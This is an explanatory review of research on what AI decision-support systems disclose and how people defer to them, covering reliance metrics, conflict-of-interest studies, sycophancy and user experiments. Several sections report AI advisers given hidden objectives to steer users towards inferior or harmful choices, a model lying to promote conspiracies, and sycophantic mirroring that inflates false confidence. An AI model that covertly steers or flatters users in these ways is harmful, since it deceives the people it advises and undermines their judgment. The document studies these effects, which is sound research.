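# What AI Decision-Support Systems Should Disclose About Their Process and About User Biases

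## Deference, mirroring and how reliance on advice is measured

A decision-support system is an AI system that gives advice, analysis or a recommendation while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to help read scans, and many people now ask general chatbots about jobs, friendships and relationships. The person may adopt the system's view without checking it, or the system may repeat the person's own view as if it were independent advice. Disclosing how the advice was produced, or how people tend to misjudge advice of this kind, could help remedy both problems.

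*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time with the children. Reasonable people answer this differently. If an assistant regularly favours one option, such as the promotion, where more than one is defensible, that option is its lean.

Process disclosure is information the system gives about itself, such as its accuracy, its confidence, a known bias, its reasoning, or the choices it made. In the parent's case, the assistant might disclose that it tends to favour career moves. Suppose the parent then asks an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps) to write to the employer, and the agent adds a request for a week's delay. That request is an unasked choice, meaning a decision the user's instructions did not specify, and telling the parent about it is also process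 disclosure.

User-bias disclosure is information about the user's likely errors of judgment. Here the assistant might warn the parent that people often accept a chatbot's recommendation without checking it. Process disclosure leaves users to work out what to do with the information, whereas in a bias warning the assistant points out the error directly. But the warning may not apply to the user, who may already be too sceptical.

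Deference means the user adopts the assistant's view, whether or not that view is right. Mirroring means the assistant adapts its answer to the view or framing the user has expressed. If the parent writes "I'm inclined to say no, my kids need me" and the assistant mirrors this by recommending no, the two end in agreement, just as they would if the parent had deferred. Some mirroring is harmless, since good personal advice has to take account of what the person cares about. It becomes sycophancy when the assistant agrees, validates or flatters beyond what the facts warrant.

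Other terms apply only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the pay rise would cover the extra childcare. Over-reliance is following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is people's tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output.

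### The advice experiment

Most research on these matters uses an experimental design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant reads a case, records a first judgment, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final judgment. To test a disclosure, researchers randomly assign some participants to see the advice alone and others to see the same advice with the disclosure, such as a line about the system's accuracy. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is an effect of the disclosure.

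Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked participants for a first judgment before showing them the AI's advice. Four showed the advice together with the question, some of them in papers that used both designs. Researchers need the first judgment to distinguish participants who deferred to the AI from those who already agreed with it.

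The design requires a first judgment, so it doesn't cover people who open a chatbot before forming any opinion, which may be the more common way to use one. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), often with no particular knowledge of the task. Most experiments also measure one-off encounters. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. A doctor may heed an alert in the first week and dismiss it in the tenth. Users could come to dismiss a disclosure in the same way, and a twenty-minute experiment would not detect the change.

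### The reliance rate, with an example

How often does a person follow the AI? Counting how often the two agree at the end gives a poor answer, because much of that agreement existed before the advice arrived. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore look only at the cases where the two disagreed at first. They define the reliance rate as

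γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

where a is the final choice, y_AI is the AI's advice and y_H is the person's own first answer. In words, it is the probability that the final choice equals the AI's advice, given that AI and person disagreed.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes/no questions with the help of an AI, and the two disagree on 40. One of them must be right each time. The AI is right on 25 of the 40 and the person on 15.

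| | Follows the AI | Keeps own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| AI wrong, person right at first | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The reliance rate is 30/40, or 75 percent. Over-reliance is 8/15 (53 percent) and under-reliance is 3/25 (12 percent). The person gets 22 + 7 = 29 of the 40 answers right. Always following the AI would have given 25, and never following it 15. This person follows the AI in more than half of the cases where it is wrong, and still does better than the AI or the person would alone.

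The reliance rate measures how much someone follows, and leaves open how well. Another person might follow the AI in three cases out of four without looking at the question at all. The rate would again be 75 percent, but the expected score would be 22.5, worse than always following. Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of error. At a rate of 30 in 40, the best attainable score is 35, which takes following all 25 correct recommendations and only five of the wrong ones. So of the 11 answers our first person missed, five come from following too often and six from following in the wrong cases. (This assumes that the questions contain enough information to tell good advice from bad every time. The benchmark Guo and colleagues use is a rational decision-maker with the information actually available, who will usually score lower.)

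The second kind of error can matter far more. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. The participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

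That is a problem for any disclosure that only makes people warier. Suppose a warning halves how often the person in the example follows the AI, to 11 of the 25 correct recommendations and 4 of the 15 wrong ones. Over-reliance improves from 53 to 27 percent, but the number of right answers falls from 29 to 22. A useful disclosure has to help people distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones, or at least prevent more errors than it causes.

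Published figures need some care because researchers define the measures differently. Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for a reliance rate above the rational one, which is 25/40 here. Raees and Papangelis divide by all the disagreements, which would turn the example's 8/15 into 8/40, or 20 percent, for the same behavior. Some papers report the switch fraction, which equals the reliance rate for yes/no questions. Others report the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. If the person in our example keeps the 60 answers that matched from the start, the agreement fraction is 90 percent, but two-thirds of those matches did not result from the advice.

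The usual measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which is how far the person's estimate moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of 40, a weight of 0.75. The fraction is inverted in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.

None of these measures detects mirroring. An assistant that always repeats the user's opinion produces no disagreements from which to calculate a reliance rate, although the user may become more confident in a mistake. To study mirroring, researchers have to vary whether the assistant adapts to what the participant has expressed, as experiments on sycophancy do.

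### Trust ratings and behaviour

Many experiments also ask participants how much they trust the system, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A questionnaire takes much less work than a set of test cases with known answers, but it measures trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is behavior. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may trust a system a great deal mainly because it agrees with them.

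People also rely on systems they say they distrust. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations (invented facts), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. The paper's explanation is that social considerations draw students to AI whatever they think of its answers, whereas asking a human expert involves social barriers. This is plausible, but interviews of this kind cannot show how common the pattern is.

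*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. In it, 407 people in Britain decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly placed less trust in the assistant's competence, but their final decisions were more likely to match its position. The experiment also varied the assistant's style. A warm tone and explanations tied to the participant's job and hobbies each reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts when used alone. Neither detectably changed the decisions. Because Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the final decision, their data cannot establish how trust and decisions affected each other.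 Still, a researcher who had measured only attitudes would have drawn the wrong conclusion about behaviour.

A disclosure may lower people's opinion of an assistant even as they keep following its advice. A company that tested the disclosure only by survey would count it as a success. Experiments on disclosure should therefore report both people's opinion of the assistant and whether they follow its advice, and give more weight to the second when the two conflict.

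### When no answer is objectively correct

The parent's decision about the job offer has no known correct answer, and neither do many of the questions people bring to chatbots, so over-reliance and under-reliance are undefined in these cases. Influence can still be measured with the switch fraction, which needs no correct answer because it only compares the person's decisions with the AI's advice. Yazan and colleagues used it for this reason, and found that between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. They also recorded how far confidence in the experts moved on a scale from 0 to 100, which picks up shifts too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

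Some people change their minds simply because they are asked twice. Yazan and colleagues' switching rate may include such people, because all of their participants talked to an assistant that argued against the budget. A cleaner test would have the assistant argue for the promotion with a random half of the participants and for family time with the other half. If the two groups then decide differently, the side the assistant argued for caused the difference. Adding a disclosure for a random half of each group would show whether disclosure narrows the gap, but not which group's decisions are better.

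One possible standard for a good decision is whether it matches the person's own values. Park and colleagues had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values, one recommended that option for other reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. When asked which they would want to consult, participants most often picked the third (40 percent of choices). This suggests that users don't simply want to hear their own conclusion, but the study measured which adviser people would like, not what they would do after the advice. Participants rejected all three chatbots in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, and in 38 percent when the chatbot would act on their behalf. A match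 with someone's values is also an unreliable test of a good decision because, as Park and colleagues recognise, the same value can motivate different actions.

### Human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Research on disclosure by advisers predates chatbots. Doctors, brokers and auditors often have a conflict of interest between their professional duty and their personal gain. The standard response has been to make them disclose it, so that clients will treat their advice with more caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosure can backfire.

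Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the experiment in full. The 147 participants were students, divided into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guess was to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and only one of these groups disclosed this incentive, in large bold type under the suggestion. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

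| | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Mean estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Mean size of estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' mean pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Having to disclose their incentive led advisers to inflate their suggestions by another $4. After the warning, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but this change was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the added inflation, so their errors grew. They also earned less, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

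As the second row of the table shows, students in this experiment generally guessed too low, so inflated advice moved the average estimate closer to the truth even though individual estimates varied more. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could therefore end up further off. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving 261 people plenty of information about houses and asking them to estimate the sale prices. This time disclosure did lead people to discount the advice significantly more. Advisers again more than offset this, raising their average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, and estimators earned over a third less than when the conflict was not disclosed.

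Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. The first is that advisers exaggerate strategically, to offset the discount they expect clients to apply to their advice. The second, which they call moral licensing, is that a warning eases the adviser's conscience because the client now knows what to expect. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

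Disclosure can also affect the client directly, and this is where trust and behaviour diverge most. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers and let one of each pair choose between two prize lotteries, one of them plainly better (98 percent of people preferred it in a pre-test). The other person gave advice, and in the conflicted pairs won a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. In those pairs, 42 percent of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, and 76 percent did when the adviser disclosed it. With larger prizes the gap widened, to 30 percent without disclosure and 75 percent with it. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended the worse lottery, those who read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down, because a refusal would now openly deny the adviser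 a prize.

Some studies find no harm from disclosure. John and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial with real reviewers of real medical manuscripts. The reviewers believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew of it, but disclosure had no effect on their ratings. Some laboratory experiments report benefits, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

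How much of this applies to an AI assistant depends on the mechanism. Moral licensing requires an adviser who would otherwise feel guilty about giving biased advice. A fixed notice under a chatbot's answer does not by itself make the answer more biased, although the company might feel less need to fix a bias it has already disclosed. The pressure to oblige requires someone who could be disappointed by a refusal. Sah and colleagues found this pressure weaker when the warning came from a third party. In that case, 53 percent took the worse lottery, compared with 75 percent when the adviser gave the warning in person. Insufficient discounting, by contrast, can happen without an adviser present. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came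 from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

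## How far people follow an assistant without noticing

A disclosure about deference is worth making only if people follow an assistant more than they should, or more than they realise. Researchers can measure an assistant's influence by choosing its opinions at random.

### An agent with randomly chosen opinions

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes. Participants worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that offered farms an optional, subsidised advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3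 to 4 percent, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

The task involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
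| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Competent analysts can disagree about whether to use difference-in-differences or levels adjustment. Difference-in-differences compares how much productivity changed over time on the enrolled farms and on the others. This cancels out any lasting difference between the two groups, but it assumes their productivity would have changed in parallel without enrollment. Levels adjustment compares the farms' productivity directly and corrects for known differences between them, so it gives a wrong estimate if the data leave out an important difference.

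For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. If they had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched the coin flip about half the time. On the four analytical decisions, they matched it 86 percent of the time.

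Some of those analysts would have picked the agent's option anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate accounts for this by comparing how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. The two figures fit together if we assume that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. Out of 100 decisions, the analyst would then choose whichever option the agent favoured in 72. The other 28 would come out the same regardless, and the coin flip would match half of them by chance, which brings the total to 86.

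Many participants probably had no opinion of their own when the agent stated its preference. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. Participants who had already taken a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent's disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than its agreement did.

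The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. Each participant made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect on recommendations. It also found no clear evidence that the agent led people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimates.

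The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. If one set of choices gives a productivity gain of 2 percent and another gives 5, applying the board's threshold leads to opposite recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of recommendations using only how the agent leaned on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. This result is only suggestive, because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes and a model of 50 people's choices can partly fit chance patterns.

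Using the agent also had large benefits. Of the analyses done without it, 55 percent had a serious flaw in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports. A warning that put analysts off using the agent could therefore leave them with worse work. Following its lean didn't count as a mistake in this trial, since both options were defensible, but it does make analysts' judgments less independent. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Ten teams using it could reach the same conclusion and seem to confirm one another when they had all adopted the model's usual choices.

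The size of the effect may be different in ordinary use. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and an assistant that merely mentions a preference may have less influence. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

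### Whether the analysts noticed

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they explained those decisions, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No participant suspected that the agent's position had been fixed in advance, and those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

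The 15 percent figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears. People justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for the method, and might not mention a human colleague who suggested it either. Some participants may have known where the idea came from. Even so, a manager reading these justifications could not tell that an AI had shaped the analysis. The ownership ratings are a better measure of what participants believed, although a person can reasonably regard an argument as their own after thinking it over and accepting it.

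Researchers examined influence more directly in an older experiment without AI. According to The Transmitter, they gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price affected their valuations as much as it affected those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. If AI advice works in the same way, warnings about deference may be least effective with experts, because they will be the most certain that the warnings apply to somebody else.

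### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Unlike the analysts' trial, where the agent gave defensible advice, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied advice that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that seldom appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to invent an answer.

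In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. The AI tool sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had generated in advance, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In the next two experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

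| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

The table shows that the wrong advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Participants without AI got more than a quarter of the questions right, so many of those with access to it must have accepted a false answer when they would otherwise have found the correct one.

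They also became much more confident. Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence after each response, and the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it (from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake). Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If the ratings are read as percentages, participants with AI were sensible to answer, given that they thought they had about a three-in-four chance of being right. Their mistake was to overestimate how reliable the advice was. By the same reasoning, participants without AI guessed too often, since their average confidence was well below 50.

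Paying for accuracy did make people more careful. They asked the AI about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and about 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In the final experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, payment still doubled the share of correct responses among those who saw it, from 7 to 14 percent. Money therefore led people to reject more of the advice as well as ask for less of it. Declining to answer remained rare, at 7 percent among paid people with AI, compared with 39 percent among paid people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of incentives on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it, so the two influences seem to operate more or less separately.

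The experiments used film trivia with tiny stakes, so the results may not apply to medical decisions. They also don't measure how often current assistants mislead people. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

Advice can also be bad because somebody designed it that way. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 233 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or what to do after a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones, such as buying a product that requires a subscription or blaming oneself for the fight. Participants rated the options,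 talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One version of the adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the steering advisers raised the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Participants' opinions of the advisers barely reflected this. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5 percent of participants called one of the steering advisers helpful, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral one. The gap was wider in the financial scenarios, but more than three-quarters still found the steering advisers helpful.

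*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the preprint of the experiment, reports that a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with influence tactics. Teaching users to recognise manipulative techniques would therefore address only a small part of the problem.

Professional knowledge may offer little protection. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on real, anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Every physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one towards harmful ones. The share of harmful decisions was 2 percent with the first set and 49 percent with the second, while correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 percent.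 Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two of the 225 suspected systematic steering. No group worked unaided, so part of the gap reflects the help physicians received under the first set of instructions.

Investors are similarly vulnerable. *KI kann Finanzentscheidungen massiv beeinflussen* describes an experiment with 3,700 people at the University of Bayreuth, which found that an AI can help investors or lead them to the worse of the available funds.

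People do not always follow AI. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equally informative rapid test did. These doctors had a familiar alternative to compare with the AI, and they saw a single diagnosis rather than having a conversation that might have persuaded them.

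### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than experiments. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, using software that summarises conversations without exposing the raw text to researchers. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, meaning that a person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or acts against their own values.

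A person may have good reasons for handing over a decision, and Sharma and colleagues regard doing so as disempowering only if it leads to one of those three outcomes. Since a transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did next, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. If the rate were one in a thousand, a service that handled ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 cases daily.

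In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for ready-made romantic messages and appeared to send them almost unchanged. The assistant supplied the wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Other users called it "Master" or "guru" and asked permission for basic decisions. A few users returned to say they regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, though the mix of users who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

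The low rate of severe cases is compatible with the 86 percent in the analysts' trial because the two studies measure different things. An analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare has formed no false belief and betrayed no values, so nothing in the transcript would stand out. Conversation logs are better suited to finding dramatic surrenders of judgment than quiet ones, because detecting a quiet one requires knowing what the person would have decided with different advice.

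Persuasion in the laboratory may also transfer poorly to everyday life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI systems which outperform expert human persuaders in experiments have comparable influence outside them. This matters most for political campaigns, which have to win the attention of people who could stop reading. It is a weaker objection to research on decision support, where the user has come with a question.

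### Persuaded, or just going along

The analysts may have adopted the agent's options because its arguments convinced them, or because agreeing took less effort than thinking it through. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not determine which. Participants repeated the agent's arguments, and some who had already taken a side switched. This looks like persuasion, although participants could have borrowed an argument afterwards to defend a choice they had hardly considered. But KIberblick notes that in 39 percent of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. The experiments on hidden objectives cannot separate the two explanations either, because the steering advisers gave a bad recommendation together with arguments for it.

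A better test keeps the AI's position fixed and varies the quality of its arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. When the model was free to lie, it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories. People who adopt whatever an AI favours would have followed it in both cases, so the arguments must have mattered a good deal. This is only partly reassuring, because false arguments worked too, and participants whose AI promoted the conspiracy came away trusting AI more than those whose AI debunked it.

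Information also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the experts could match the AI only when it was limited to human speed and human-length messages. Someone who receives a lot of evidence very quickly may well be responding to reasons, but has little chance to check them.

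There is also evidence for a more passive process. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they cannot persuade, so they never rehearse the reasons for their own view. When the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When participants could not reply to the message, the AI lost its advantage. The strength of the arguments alone would not explain this pattern, because people responded differently to the same kind of persuader depending on its label.

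The film experiments come closest to showing people simply going along with an answer. Participants who read that a uniform was a certain colour had no argument to evaluate, so they could only accept or reject the answer. They rejected more of these answers when they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that some of the acceptance was careless. Their confidence ratings suggest that much of the rest was sincere.

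What an assistant should disclose depends on whether people follow it because its argument convinced them or because they didn't think about the choice. In the analysts' trial, the agent was honest but seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Participants who found its argument convincing would have needed to hear the opposing one. A general warning about deference would have given them no reason to doubt an argument they had already examined. Participants who accepted an option without thinking about it would first have had to notice that there was a choice.

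## How an assistant that mirrors its user changes decisions

An assistant that mirrors its users may make them surer without changing their minds, and that can matter just as much. A parent who is 60 percent sure that a pay rise would cover the extra childcare might do more sums before accepting the job, but at 92 percent might accept without doing them.

### How agreement comes to look like evidence

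*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this can happen without any wishful thinking by the user. The user tells the assistant what they suspect, the assistant responds with examples that fit the suspicion, and the user revises their belief as if the examples were a fair sample of the facts. In symbols, the user assumes that each piece of data d comes from p(d | true process), when the assistant has drawn it from p(d | h*), where h* is the user's hypothesis.

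A parent who is 60 percent sure that the pay rise will be enough has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The parent writes that it will probably be enough, and the assistant offers three facts in support: a cheap nursery nearby, a tax allowance and a low estimate of travel costs. If each fact is twice as likely to turn up when the pay rise is enough as when it isn't, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, doubles the odds for each fact: 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12. Odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a confidence of about 92 percent.

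The doubling is correct only if the assistant would have reported unfavourable facts just as readily. If it would have come up with three supporting facts whether or not the pay rise was enough, those facts are not evidence either way, and the parent should still be 60 percent sure. The parent cannot tell from the facts alone which calculation applies.

Many cases fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the assistant finds several true facts at a time and reports the most favourable. Each fact has a two-in-three chance of being favourable if the pay rise is enough, and a one-in-three chance if it isn't. With two facts to choose from, the probability that at least one is favourable is 8/9 if the pay rise is enough and 5/9 if it isn't, so a favourable report should raise the odds that it is enough by a factor of 1.6, not 2. With ten to choose from, there is nearly always a favourable one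 whether or not the pay rise is enough, so the report should barely change the odds.

| How the assistant chose each of the three facts | Factor per fact | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported whatever it found | 2 | 92% |
| Best of two true facts | 1.6 | 86% |
| Best of ten true facts | 1.02 | 61% |
| Would have shown support regardless | 1 | 60% |

The parent could be reading the same three facts in every row, so they need to know how the assistant selected them. That includes how many other facts it found, what the unfavourable ones were, and whether it would have given the same list to someone who wrote that the pay rise was probably too small. Checking that the three facts are true, or asking for sources, would not reveal this. A developer can check whether the list changes by sending the assistant both versions of the message.

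By the same reasoning, an objection from an agreeable assistant is stronger evidence than it seems. If the assistant reports the more favourable of two facts and that fact is still unfavourable, the other must be too, so the odds should fall to a quarter of what they were, not to a half.

An assistant that mirrors its users makes each of them more and more certain of the hypothesis they happened to voice, whether it is right or wrong, so confidence stops being a useful sign of who is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users voice hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, the average belief across many users stays where it started, so mirroring does not push people towards falsehoods in particular.

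In a long conversation, the effects of mirroring can build up, because each answer shapes the opinion that the user voices next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations with a user who began undecided and reasoned perfectly, except for assuming that the chatbot was impartial. The user almost never became 99 percent confident of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but did so half the time when it always said whatever best supported the user's latest opinion, inventing facts where necessary. Restricting the chatbot to true facts or warning the simulated user made this rarer, but neither prevented it. Even a chatbot that catered to the user in only one response out of ten did measurable harm. A simulation can't establish how often real people spiral in this way,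 but it does show that they need not be foolish or careless to do so.

### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

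Most people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "each number goes up by two". A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess without testing it. The researchers varied the agent's instructions across participants. One version picked sequences that fitted the participant's guess, one picked sequences that broke it, and one took random sequences of even numbers from a list. A default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

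| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default agent | 5.9% | +5.4 |

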